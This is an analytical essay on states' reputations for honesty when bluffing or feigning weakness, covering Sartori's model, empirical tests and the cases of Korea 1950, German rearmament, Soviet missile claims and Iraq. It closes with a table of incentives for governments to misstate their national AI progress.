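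Sartori warns on her MIT page, *Research & Publications*, that the mathematics in the 2002 article contains typos, and she refers readers to the book's appendix. This simplified example has the same structure but uses invented numbers.

A rival wants something the state holds. It is worth between 0 and 1 to each of them, with every value equally likely, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each would win a war half the time, and a war would do 0.3 worth of damage to each. If nothing else were at stake, the state would fight only over something worth more than 0.6 to it.

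The state either threatens to fight or stays silent, and the rival then presses its claim or drops it. If the rival presses, the state fights or gives in. If the state gives in after threatening to fight, rivals ignore what it says in the next two disputes. The state weights each future dispute five-sixths as much as the one before.

With a clean record, the state behaves as follows:

- If the issue is worth less than 0.19 to it, it stays silent and gives in.
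- If the issue is worth between 0.19 and 0.4, it bluffs, which means that it makes a threat but gives in if the rival presses.
- If the issue is worth more than 0.4, it makes a threat and fights if the rival presses.

| | Clean record | After a caught bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals that press despite a threat | 65% | 85% |
| Chance that the state keeps the issue without a war | 29% | 15% |
| Chance of war | 39% | 34% |
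| State's average payoff | 0.17 | 0.11 |

A clean record is worth about 0.065 per dispute, so losing it for two disputes lowers the state's payoff by 0.1 in present terms. This loss deters bluffs over minor issues. If the issue is worth 0.1, a bluff has a 35% chance of saving 0.1 and a 65% chance of losing 0.1 in credibility, so the state loses 0.03 on average. If the issue is worth 0.3, the state gains 0.04 on average, because it has more to win and the penalty is the same. The state therefore still bluffs sometimes, and about a quarter of all threats are bluffs. Rivals know this but still take threats more seriously than they would without the penalty, because the state would carry out the other three-quarters.

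War is slightly more common when the state has a clean record. Once it has made a threat, the state will fight over an issue worth 0.5, because fighting brings it −0.05 and giving in brings it −0.1. A reputation for honesty therefore makes it harder for a state to back down, much as a public promise does.

The result depends on how long rivals remember. If they ignored a caught bluffer for only one dispute, the penalty in this example would deter too few bluffs for rivals to have reason to believe any threat. The result also depends on expectations. The original numbers support another equilibrium in which rivals never believe threats, and one in which the state never bluffs because its record is so valuable that it would fight over an issue worth only 0.15 to protect it.

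### Why it can be wise to concede

A state with a clean record gives up issues worth less than 0.19, even though a bluff might have saved them. It benefits when a more important issue comes up. For an issue worth 0.9, making a threat gains the state 0.41 on average if its record is clean, compared with 0.26 if it has been caught bluffing.

Sartori describes this as a trade of issues over time, in which states concede more often on issues they care less about and get their way more often on those they care more about. This contradicts the older advice, associated with the economist Thomas Schelling, that a state should stand firm even in small disputes to show that it will stand firm in large ones.

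The two kinds of advice protect different reputations. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) define a signalling reputation as a reputation for doing what one says one will do, and a reputation for resolve as one for not backing down in a certain class of disputes. Behaviour that helps one of these reputations can damage the other.

| What the state does | Reputation for honesty | Reputation for resolve |
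|---|---|---|
| Threatens and then fights | Improves | Improves |
| Concedes without making a threat | Stays intact | Suffers |
| Threatens and then gives in | Suffers | Suffers |
| Promises restraint and then attacks | Suffers | Improves |

In Sartori's 2002 model, conceding does not hurt a state's reputation for resolve, because its willingness to fight over one issue is unrelated to its willingness to fight over the next. Sartori drops this assumption in a 2016 working paper, *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*. If the hidden part of a state's resolve partly carries over between issues, rivals can learn from its past behaviour, and standing firm may make the next challenger more careful. But if too little carries over, past behaviour is irrelevant.

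Reputations can also fail to form if resolve carries over too much from one crisis to the next. Rivals can learn that a state is resolved only if unresolved states accept a low offer that resolved ones refuse. An unresolved state that accepts gives up the chance to pass as resolved in the next crisis. If it expects to still be unresolved then, it will need that chance, and the challenger may be unwilling to offer enough to make up for the loss.

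Sartori also finds that such reputations form more easily when the same two states face each other repeatedly. A challenger that expects to face the same state again benefits from learning how resolved that state is, so it is more willing to risk making a demand to find out.

### Claims about capability

Sartori's 2002 model is about honesty over willingness to fight. Applying it to claims about capability is an extension, and two differences matter.

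How much a state values an issue may change completely by the next dispute, but its army usually does not. Sartori gives the hidden part of military capability as an example of something that often persists. A state caught exaggerating its army's strength would therefore lose credibility and also show its rival that it is weak and likely to stay weak for some time. This should make it more careful about bluffing.

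Second, such a lie is harder to catch. A rival tests a threat to fight as soon as it presses its claim. But if a state says it has a powerful weapon and then backs down, it may have been lying, or it may have the weapon but not care enough about the issue to use it. The rival may not find out which until there is a war. This difference probably matters more when outsiders cannot inspect the capability, but neither the 2002 model nor the 2016 paper settles the question.

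### The sceptics' case

Governments have acted as if reputation mattered. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) recount in *What American Credibility Myth?* that a 1965 US Defense Department memo attributed 70% of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. Sceptics reply that leaders worry about their own reputations but give little attention to their rivals' reputations.

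The political scientist Daryl Press studied what German leaders in the 1930s and American leaders during the Cold War said when they had to decide whether an adversary would stand firm. The German leaders had seen Britain and France back down, but Press found no evidence that either group based its predictions on the adversary's record. In his view, leaders make a "current calculus", asking whether the adversary has the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to want to. The Berlin crises are especially hard to explain if bluffing makes a state's later threats less believable, because Soviet leaders set deadlines and let them pass, yet Western governments kept taking their threats seriously.

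Jonathan Mercer argues on psychological grounds that leaders put an adversary's backing down to circumstances, such as an unfavourable military balance, but put its standing firm down to its character. A state can therefore earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but can't easily earn one for lacking it. If Mercer is right, rivals may also blame a caught bluff on circumstances, which would weaken the penalty in Sartori's model.

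Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo first reply that past behaviour may influence leaders' estimates of an adversary's interests even when no one mentions it. Saddam Hussein thought Americans would not accept heavy casualties, and he traced this belief partly to their withdrawal from Lebanon after an attack on US marines in 1983. A historian who found only the remark that "the Americans won't accept casualties" might classify it as a judgment about interests, although it was based partly on what the Americans had done in Lebanon.

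The second reply is that the sceptics look at reputation too late, once a crisis has begun and troop movements and negotiations provide newer information. A poor reputation does most of its damage earlier, when a rival is deciding whether to start a crisis. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister expected Britain to negotiate, as it had over other colonial questions since the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain fought instead. The case shows that leaders use a rival's record and that the record can mislead them.

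### Do states that back down face more challenges?

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they asked whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a state's reputation as damaged if it had given in without using force, and assumed the damage faded over ten years.

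A state that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down in ten years, after accounting for the two sides' military power, the distance between them and how many disputes the state had recently been in. The effect also appeared within the same pair of states over time, so it doesn't come only from lasting differences between countries.

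The details suggest how far a reputation travels:

- States that had not been involved in the earlier dispute also became more likely to issue a challenge, but by about 60% rather than 100%.
- After giving in over territory, a state was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge. Giving in over other matters had no clear effect on territorial challenges.
- A state that had not fought and won in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had done so the year before.
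- A change of leader made no measurable difference.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) that these figures measure who won earlier disputes, not what anyone believed about the winners. A state that wins may face fewer challenges because it is good at winning. The objection is reasonable, since a retreat may reveal weakness that the usual measures of military power miss. But a rival could still learn from the record, though what it learns may be about capability as well as resolve.

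Pfundstein Chamberlain's own evidence shows more clearly that a state can carry out its threats and still be thought to lack resolve. She found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to change its behaviour, yet after the Cold War such threats failed more often than they succeeded. Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam believed that the United States would attack, but he resisted because he doubted that it would make the sacrifices needed to overthrow him. Pfundstein Chamberlain therefore distinguishes willingness to start a war from willingness to suffer or inflict losses in one.

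The sceptics' strongest argument is against the claim that a state must fight in one place to be believed everywhere. The evidence that past behaviour plays no role is weaker. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* reviews recent books on the subject and describes them as a step towards agreement that reputation matters, with more attention to the conditions under which it does.

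Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result raises a doubt about Sartori's theory, though. If giving in doubles the risk of a new challenge, an honest concession may hurt a state more than she suggests. Their measure doesn't settle this, because it groups states that gave in at once with states that threatened first and then backed down. On Sartori's account, only the second group should lose credibility. A test that separated the two would show how much of the added risk comes from yielding and how much from bluffing.

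### Evidence on honesty itself

Sartori's own tests use militarised disputes from 1816 to 1993 to examine whether a defender's reputation for honesty affects how disputes escalate and whether rivals start them. She finds that states with such reputations use diplomacy more successfully. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, summarise her result differently, saying that diplomacy changed an adversary's mind only if the state had already built its credibility by using force. This account fits poorly with the theory, in which a state can also stay credible by conceding without a threat.

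Bluffs are hard to identify in any test of this kind. A state that threatens and then gives in may never have meant to fight, or it may have meant to and then learned that its rival was stronger than expected. Rivals face the same problem, so they may punish an honest state for lying when it has only changed its mind.

A study of American threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000, summarised by PoliSciData, is consistent with Sartori's work. Targets were significantly less likely to comply when the United States had recently backed down from a threat against another state, and more likely to comply when it had recently imposed sanctions on one that resisted. This is good evidence that targets notice whether a state carries out its threats, but it doesn't show whether they think a state that backed down was dishonest or merely unwilling to bear the cost of sanctions.

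Private diplomacy is harder for the theory to explain. As Trager points out, fear of being caught bluffing can't explain why Russia believed Germany's vague warning in 1876, so states must sometimes have other reasons to believe each other's statements.

### Threats in the laboratory

Tingley and Walter tested whether a threat can work when there is no reputation for honesty to lose. Students played a game in which a defender met eight challengers in turn. One defender in three was strong and preferred fighting to giving in, while the others were weak and earned 160 points by giving in but only 70 by fighting. Each challenger saw how the defender had responded to earlier challenges, but didn't know whether the defender was strong or weak.

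The students first played five rounds of eight without messages. The experimenters then let defenders tell each challenger whether they would fight. Only that challenger saw the message, and the two met only once in each round, so a defender couldn't build a reputation for keeping its word. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight, and challengers should ignore the threat.

Defenders made threats in 91% of cases, but challengers still paid attention to them. In their first meeting with a defender, 83% of challengers entered when there were no messages, compared with 38% after a threat. The effect had mostly disappeared by the third meeting, once challengers could judge the defender by its past actions.

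Weak defenders were also more likely to fight in the first meeting if they had said they would. On average, the same people fought 16% more often than when they couldn't send messages, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even those who had already given in to an earlier challenger fought 17% of the time after a threat, compared with less than 3% without messages.

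Tingley and Walter suggest that some players used threats to show that they understood the game. Others may have disliked lying or wanted to be consistent. Those explanations could apply to leaders too. But the main results come from only 16 students in each role, all of whom had first played without messages. The experiment shows that a threat can influence people who know nothing else about the sender. It doesn't test Sartori's mechanism, because nobody who lied could lose credibility with later challengers.

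An experiment by Croson, Boles and Murnighan, which Tingley and Walter describe, comes closer. Pairs of people bargained repeatedly, and each could lie about what they would get if the bargaining failed. Lying brought better terms in the short run, but liars suffered for it later. What a person would get without a deal corresponds to what a state would get from war, so the result gives some support to extending Sartori's theory from resolve to capability. However, the participants could discover each other's lies, whereas a state that hides a weapon or the weakness of its army may go undetected for years.

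### Does the same concern limit feigned weakness?

These tests all involve states or people that claimed too much, so the models are the only basis for inferring whether a wish to be believed later would also stop a strong state from hiding its strength.

In Sartori's model, a state incurs the penalty when it says it will fight and then does not. A strong state that stays silent, or makes a modest demand and then fights unexpectedly well, has told no lie that rivals could punish. A government that flatly denies having a weapon takes a greater risk, because discovery of the weapon would prove that it lied.

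Rivals can still learn from silence that proved misleading. The next time the state seems weak, they may suspect another feint and prepare for war sooner. In Slantchev's model, fewer strong states can pass as weak when the rival is more suspicious from the start.

But that need not leave the state worse off. In Slantchev's first example, a strong state does as well by making a high demand as by hiding its strength, and it would do better if rivals became certain it was strong. A state caught bluffing loses credibility and may also look weak, but one caught hiding its strength at least gains a reputation for strength, which helps it win concessions.

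A state caught hiding a build-up is likely to suffer for it when it later wants to reassure its rivals. It will find it harder to convince them that it isn't hiding another, and they may insist on inspections or act on weaker evidence. A rising state that needs several more years without interference should therefore worry more about exposure than a state that only wants a better bargain in the present dispute.

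## What did states do in past crises, and did it work?

Slantchev's model of feigned weakness and Sartori's theory of reputation both draw on China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China warned the United States to stay out of North Korea, then hid the army that could have made the warning believable. Records from three other cases also let us compare what a state claimed with what it had. Germany hid its rearmament and then exaggerated it, the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it had not built, and Iraq failed to convince its enemies that it had given up its weapons.

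### China's warning and its hidden army

By the end of September 1950, an American-led United Nations force had shattered the North Korean army that had invaded the South in June. President Truman could stop at the 38th parallel, the old border, or go on and unify Korea. At one in the morning on 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, called in the Indian ambassador and told him that China would send troops if UN forces crossed the parallel. The version that reached Washington made an exception for South Korean troops, but Donggil Kim (2016), in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*, found no such exception in the Chinese documents.

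American officials did not believe the warning and suspected China of using the ambassador to plant it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told British diplomats the next day that it was probably a bluff, that hesitation would be the greater risk, and that it was too late to stop the advance. *The Big Question*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history, reports that on 14 October the intelligence staff of General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, placed such threats "in a category of diplomatic blackmail". The following day, MacArthur met Truman on Wake Island and put the chance of Chinese intervention at "very little", and nobody present disagreed. He thought China could get at most 60,000 men across the border at the Yalu River, and that his air force would slaughter them if they tried to reach Pyongyang.

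Chinese troops were about to cross into Korea or had already begun. The Army history dates the first crossings to 13 or 14 October. Chen (1992), in *The Sino-Soviet Alliance and China's Entry into the Korean War*, dates the main crossing to the evening of 19 October, based on the Chinese orders. The Army history counts about 180,000 Chinese soldiers in Korea by the end of that month and about 300,000 by the third week of November. On 24 November, MacArthur's command estimated between 44,851 and 70,051, less than a quarter of the true figure. American charts showed twelve Chinese divisions, according to the CIA (1988), but thirty attacked.

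The troops marched at night and hid by day. The Army history describes a march early in 1951 in which a division covered 18 miles a night for 18 nights. It set off at seven in the evening, stopped at three and had every man and animal under camouflage by half past five. If an aircraft appeared while troops were moving in daylight, they had to freeze, and officers could shoot anyone who did not. Slantchev quotes this account without giving the date of the march, but according to the Army history, the first troops probably moved in much the same way. UN aircraft never spotted any of those first troops before the two sides met on the ground.

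But the Americans also had evidence that they explained away. By 23 November, they held 96 Chinese prisoners, who together had named six armies of three divisions each. When the first prisoners described a large Chinese force, MacArthur's intelligence staff called the report "unconfirmed and thereby unaccepted". China had also given its units false names. An army of about 30,000 men was called the 54th Unit, and the Americans first took it for a small detachment and later for a single division. MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Charles Willoughby, suggested that each division the Americans had identified might have sent only a battalion.

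Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* accuses Willoughby of having "doctored the intelligence" so that MacArthur could advance to the border. The Army history gives a milder explanation: disbelief in China's threats, the night marches and the habit of rejecting reports that nobody could confirm. The Brookings account also says 260,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed the river by 19 October, which is hard to reconcile with the Army's count for the end of the month.

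China's conduct in the field added to the mistake. Its troops attacked on 25 October, mauled several South Korean regiments and an American one, then broke off and disappeared on 6 November. American concern faded from about 10 November. The Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, wrote in his memoirs that he had pulled back to look weak and draw the enemy further in. MacArthur resumed his offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counter-attack broke it within days.

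This worked about as well as any military deception on record. China drove the UN forces back to the 38th parallel. Shen adds in *Revisiting Stalin's and Mao's Motivations in the Korean War* that China gained a buffer state on its border and a stronger alliance with the Soviet Union, which now sent it large amounts of aid. But China also had to fight the United States for more than two and a half years, and the United Nations declared it an aggressor. Whether the secrecy served China's purposes therefore depends on whether China wanted to stop the Americans without fighting and could have done so.

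### What Chinese leaders wanted, month by month

Chinese and Russian documents that have come out since the 1980s show that China's leaders changed their minds several times.

- **July and August.** Mao Zedong was ready to send troops while North Korea was still winning. On 12 July he offered North Korea 320,000 men if it asked for them. On 26 August, Zhou told military leaders he regretted that China had not already used its new border army to help drive the South Koreans into the sea.
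- **September.** After the American landing at Inchon on 15 September, Chinese leaders became more cautious. On 21 September, Mao told Zhou and the regional commander in the north-east not to let anyone know that China intended to send troops.
- **2 and 3 October.** Stalin asked China to intervene. Mao drafted an acceptance, but most of his colleagues were against it, and he sent a very different message. The Russian text, which the Wilson Center has published, has Mao warning of "extremely serious consequences" and describing his troops as extremely poorly equipped.
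- **5 to 12 October.** The party leadership decided to intervene after all, on condition that Soviet aircraft protected its troops. When Stalin said they would not be ready for at least two months, Mao called off the crossing. *Ciphered Telegram No. 25553*, also from the Wilson Center's archive, contains his report that he had ordered a halt.
- **13 and 14 October.** The leadership reversed itself again and decided to go in without air cover.

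Zhou gave his warning within hours of Mao's message to Stalin. If that message was a refusal, as Kim and the Soviet ambassador read it, China was threatening to do something it had just decided not to do. The American officials who called the warning a bluff would have been right when it reached them, but wrong about ten days later.

Kim reports that Shen reads the message differently and thinks Mao was stalling while he won over his colleagues and sought better terms from Stalin. But on 3 October Mao also told an envoy from North Korea, an ally in desperate trouble, that China would help in any way except by sending troops, which suggests he meant it.

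In Kim's account of the October 13 decision, Peng persuaded the leadership that if Chinese troops took up positions in the mountains north of Pyongyang, the Americans would become worried and stop. Peng argued that China would then hold the northern part of Korea without a fight and gain six months to train with Soviet weapons. Mao wrote the next day that if the enemy stayed at Pyongyang and the port of Wonsan for those six months, China would not attack either.

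Peng had some reason to expect this. MacArthur had ordered his non-Korean troops to stop at a line not far north of those cities. To calm China, Britain had also assured it through India that only Korean troops would operate near the border. These assurances seem to have made intervention look low-risk. MacArthur moved the line north on 17 October and abolished it a week later. On 21 October, Mao changed the plan to an attack on the South Koreans.

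The plan had an obvious flaw, because troops who marched at night and hid by day could not worry anyone. China could have announced their arrival but did not, perhaps because it expected the Americans to find them or because the troops were too vulnerable to air attack to move openly.

### Three explanations for the secrecy

In 1966, Thomas Schelling was puzzled that China had hidden its troops. He thought that a large and conspicuous Chinese force might have persuaded the UN command to settle for what it had already won. Slantchev answers that openness was too risky, because if it had failed to deter the Americans, they could have bombed the troops on the road or put more effort into the war. China therefore accepted a smaller chance of deterring them in return for a better chance of winning.

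Chinese leaders knew that visible troop movements were a signal. In September, Zhou told the Soviet ambassador that Britain and the United States would become very worried if China moved troops from its southern provinces to Manchuria. Mao's order to keep quiet followed within days. This fits Slantchev's explanation, but the mid-October plan does not, because it depended on the Americans noticing the troops and halting. His model is also about a strong state that knows it is strong. In early October, Chinese leaders thought their army was badly equipped and would be helpless against American aircraft. They may have hidden it mainly to get it to the front alive. Peng's withdrawal in November, after the fighting had begun, fits the idea of looking weak to make the enemy careless much better.

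Sartori argues that China's diplomats had lost their credibility with the Americans by October 1950 because China had repeatedly threatened to take Taiwan that year and had not done so. China did postpone the invasion after Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. But Kim and the Army history quote different reasons for disbelief. Officials distrusted the Indian ambassador. They also thought that the Soviet Union did not want a wider war, and that China's best chance to intervene had passed in the summer, when UN forces held only a corner of the peninsula. *The Big Question* also stresses MacArthur's faith in air power.

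*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007) gives a simpler explanation, that American officials formed assumptions at the start of the war and held on to them, in some cases even after China had intervened. This is hard to reconcile with Sartori's explanation. If officials doubted China only because it had made empty threats, the capture of Chinese soldiers should have changed their minds quickly, yet MacArthur's staff spent a month explaining the prisoners away. Acheson's remark that it was too late to stop also suggests that even a believable warning might have failed.

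Chen thinks that China's leaders were inclined to fight well before the Americans came near China's border. In his account, Mao saw Korea as both a security matter and part of a wider revolution in Asia, and he held back in the summer only because preparations were unfinished, Stalin was cautious and the Koreans had not asked for help. Kim says that Chen sees Zhou's warning as a way to gain time and justify the war in advance. If China wanted the war, it is easy to explain why it hid its troops.

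Chen's case is strong for August but weaker for October, partly because he wrote in 1992 without some of the Russian documents. He believed that Mao had sent Stalin the acceptance drafted on 2 October, but according to Kim, Mao never sent it. A leader set on war would also probably not have cancelled the crossing on 12 October or planned for six months without fighting. Chen mentions the six-month plan but attributes it to the loss of Soviet air cover and treats it as a postponement.

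| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise was worth more than deterrence | Chinese leaders discussing whether to show their troops, and deciding that this would cost too much if war came | An order for secrecy in September, but a plan in mid-October that needed the Americans to notice |
| Empty threats over Taiwan had cost China its credibility | American officials citing Taiwan when they dismissed the warning | Officials citing the messenger, Soviet caution and a missed opportunity |
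| China wanted the war | Orders to attack whether or not the Americans stopped | Eagerness in August, a refusal and a cancelled crossing in October, then a defensive plan |

A change in the Chinese government's aims fits the documents better than any of these explanations alone. The government was willing to fight in August and tried to avoid a war in early October. In mid-October it hoped to frighten the Americans into halting, and it turned to surprise when they kept advancing. The most useful missing evidence is a record of why Chinese leaders kept the crossing secret after 13 October, even though their plan would have worked better if the Americans had known about it.

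It is also hard to say whether Schelling's open deployment would have worked. The fighting in late October was a partial test, because it proved to the Americans that some Chinese troops were in Korea, and they advanced anyway. But they thought they faced a few tens of thousands of men, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had seen 300,000.

### German rearmament, hidden and then exaggerated

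Within twenty years, Germany misled its rivals both by feigning weakness and by bluffing strength. *Covert German Rearmament, 1919–1939* (Barton Whaley, 1984) and *German Strategic Deception in the 1930s* (Michael Mihalka, RAND Corporation, 1980) describe this history.

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and an air force. In the 1920s, the army secretly evaded these limits with Soviet help, training pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the cooperation in December 1926, and a German politician denounced it in parliament. The Allies did little, and their arms inspectors left Germany early the next year.

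The danger grew when Hitler took power and began to rearm much faster. Four days after becoming chancellor in 1933, he told his senior commanders that the most dangerous period would be during the build-up. If France had real statesmen, he said, it would attack before Germany was ready. This is unusually direct evidence that a leader wanted to hide growing strength because he feared preventive action. His government went on disguising military aviation as civil flying and sports clubs. In 1940, his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, told German journalists that France ought to have marched in 1933 but had let Germany slip through the danger zone.

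In March 1935, Germany announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription. Later that month, Hitler told two visiting British ministers that his air force had caught up with Britain's. It had not, and many of its aircraft were trainers or converted transports. The British Air Ministry doubted the claim, but the government, under pressure in Parliament, sped up its own air programme in May. The boast therefore helped provoke the kind of response that Germany had tried to prevent by keeping its air force secret.

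Germany kept exaggerating its air power. In August 1938, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, it invited the head of the French air force, General Joseph Vuillemin, to tour its airfields and factories. His hosts showed him a fast new Heinkel fighter and let him think it was going into mass production, although only a few prototypes existed. Vuillemin warned that the French air force would last about two weeks in a war. A month later, the German general Hellmuth Felmy reported to his superiors that their own air force lacked the means to wage a war of destruction against Britain.

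Britain and France gave way at Munich at the end of September, but it is hard to say how much the deception contributed. Their governments had many other reasons to avoid war, including public opinion and slow rearmament. British planners had also predicted for years that bombing would cause enormous casualties, and their worst-case assumptions created much of the fear that Germany wanted to create.

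Three things had changed by 1935. Germany was becoming strong enough that an attack on it would be costly, so it had less to fear from being noticed. It was also running out of ways to hide an air force of that size, and a British government paper had openly cited German rearmament earlier in March. Finally, Hitler now wanted territorial concessions, which he could not win with the secrecy that protected the build-up.

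These causes are difficult to separate because they arose together. The fear of attack is the best documented, because of Hitler's remarks in 1933. The end of that fear could explain why Germany became open about its strength, but not why it lied about it. Explaining the lies also requires the wish to intimidate. The sequence suggests that a rising state may be most likely to bluff just after it stops hiding its strength, when it is strong enough to threaten others but not as strong as it would like to be.

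### Soviet missile claims, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but over the next four years the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used them to support separate claims about how many missiles were ready to fire. Early in 1959, he said that mass production was under way. That November, he told journalists that one factory had produced 250 missiles in a year.

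In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966), Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush concluded that Soviet statements about the country's missile force were a deliberate deception. The Soviet Union had chosen not to build many of its first missiles, which were huge, slow to prepare and easy to hit, but it still tried to get some of the political benefit of a large force.

American intelligence agencies could not see inside the Soviet Union well enough to check how many missiles it had. In 1958, they thought it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within two or three years of deploying its first ten. In early 1960, they predicted it would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational launch pads in 1961, apart from those at its test range.

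Khrushchev was only partly responsible for this error. Some Americans also inflated the threat, and the Soviet boasts helped them do it. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, consistently made the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

Satellites ended the secrecy that the bluff depended on. In August 1960, the United States recovered the first film from its Corona programme. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the previous U-2 spy plane flights combined. Further missions failed to find the missiles, and in September 1961 the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. On 21 October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He said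 little about how the government knew. Green and Long later found much the same approach in the American handling of stealth aircraft.

Khrushchev got a good deal of prestige from his missiles, and at home they helped him justify large cuts in the army. He did not get what he most wanted from the West, a change in the status of Berlin. He set deadlines for it in 1958 and 1961, and withdrew the second on 17 October 1961, four days before Gilpatric spoke. The speech therefore cannot have caused the withdrawal, although Khrushchev may already have suspected that the Americans knew he was bluffing.

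The bluff also left the Soviet Union worse off militarily. Kennedy expanded the Minuteman missile and Polaris submarine programmes in early 1961, before new estimates had settled whether the Soviets were ahead, and the United States soon had the kind of lead it had feared the Soviets had. Horelick and Rush saw the 1962 decision to put missiles in Cuba partly as an attempt to correct that imbalance quickly. If they are right, the exposure of the bluff helped lead to the secret deployment in Cuba and the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

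### Iraq's missing weapons, 1991 to 2003

After its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under UN inspection. It declared some of its weapons, hid others, and that summer secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden. It kept poor records and had no inspectors present, so it could not later prove what it had destroyed. In 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to much more biological weapons work than it had declared, and inspectors came to treat its denials as lies.

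By 2002, the United States believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Iraq was weaker than the United States had thought, but it had failed to correct that belief, and the invasion toppled its government.

The best-known explanation is that Saddam deliberately maintained doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that he wanted Iran to think he might still have them. In 2004 he told an FBI interviewer that he had feared Iran discovering Iraq's weakness more than he feared the American reaction. Baliga and Sjöström modelled this situation, in which uncertainty about whether a state is armed helps protect it when it is not.

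Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this view in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), using records from inside the Iraqi regime. She argues that Iraq's leaders had trapped themselves, because each new admission about the past might have helped to clear their name but also proved that they had lied and gave their enemies a reason to keep sanctions in place. Saddam also struggled to get his own officials to cooperate. They had orders first to hide things and later to reveal them, and many feared the consequences of either. The resulting confusion looked to outsiders like a deliberate policy.

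An episode from February 2003 fits her argument well. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the UN Security Council an intercepted message in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. It sounded like a cover-up. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi documents for *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), concluded that the regime was by then trying to comply and wanted no trace left of weapons it no longer had.

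Braut-Hegghammer's account is more convincing on Iraq's day-to-day dealings with inspectors because it rests on what officials said to each other at the time. Saddam gave his explanation to the FBI after his capture, when he had reason to present a disaster as a strategy. But both accounts can be partly true. Saddam could not prove his innocence, and he may have taken some comfort in Iran's being unsure too. Prewar records in which he gave Iran as his reason for obstructing inspections would considerably strengthen the older view.

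If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the models' standard real-world example of strategic ambiguity was mostly a state's failure to be believed, and the United States mistook what was largely disorder for deception.

### The deceptions that nobody discovered

Historians know about these four cases because something exposed them. Armies overran Germany and Iraq and captured their files. Satellites observed the Soviet Union, and its archives partly opened after it collapsed in 1991. China revealed its army when it attacked. A state that lied successfully, never fought and kept its archives closed would not appear on a list like this.

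This can distort estimates of how often lies work. Suppose states try 100 bluffs and half succeed. If historians discover 40 of the 50 failures but only 10 of the 50 successes, they will conclude that bluffing works one time in five.

The historical record of feigned weakness has a different bias. A successful surprise attack exposes the feint, but a settlement leaves the rival, and perhaps everyone else, believing that the state was weak. In Slantchev's first example, half of the strong states feign weakness, and the rival always accepts their low demands. A historian who looked for feints only in this model's wars would therefore find none, even though they are common.

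We therefore can't tell much about whether bluffs or feints are more common by counting the known cases of each. Bluffs are probably easier to find, since they involve public claims that someone can check later. These four cases are also not a random sample. Scholars return to them because they were dramatic and ended in war or came close to it. An ordinary dispute in which a government quietly understated its army's strength and accepted a modest deal would have attracted much less attention.

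Even the known cases can be misleading. Mao's colleagues may have meant what they told Stalin in early October, and Iraq's officials may have been hiding much less than they seemed to be. A better study would start with a list of disputes, chosen without regard to whether anyone suspected deception, and compare what each government said about its power with what it privately believed. Researchers would need the secret files of states that won or were never caught, and those states have the least reason to release them.

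## Which way do incentives push a state that speaks about its AI progress?

A government has much the same reasons to mislead about its AI progress as about its army. But its rival is usually building the same technology and may still catch up, so the rival's reaction depends on how wide it thinks the gap is.

A state may overstate its progress to deter a rival, either from attacking or from trying to compete. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as examples of states showing their capabilities for this purpose. A state may also overstate its progress to attract investment or to win over allies who are choosing whose AI to depend on. If a rival government stops it from buying advanced AI chips, it may want to show that these export controls have failed.

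A state may instead understate its progress to avoid export controls or sabotage, or to avoid spurring its rival to work faster. If it expects a conflict, it may also want its AI's capabilities to come as a surprise.

| Motive | Gap that the speaker wants others to believe in | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deter a rival | Large, with the speaker ahead | The rival gives up only if it thinks it can't win |
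| Win allies | Large, with the speaker ahead | Allies want the better technology |
| Attract investment | Small, or large with the speaker ahead | Governments pay to win a close race, and private investors prefer a leader |
| Show that export controls fail | Small | The controls were meant to keep the gap wide |
| Avoid export controls | Large, with the speaker behind | A state that is far behind seems no threat |
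| Avoid sabotage | Small if the speaker is ahead, large if it is behind | The rival fears a state that is about to pull away |
| Avoid a faster rival | Too large to close, or no lead at all | The rival hurries when it thinks it can still close the gap |
| Keep surprise | Small if the speaker is ahead, large if it is behind | The rival prepares less |

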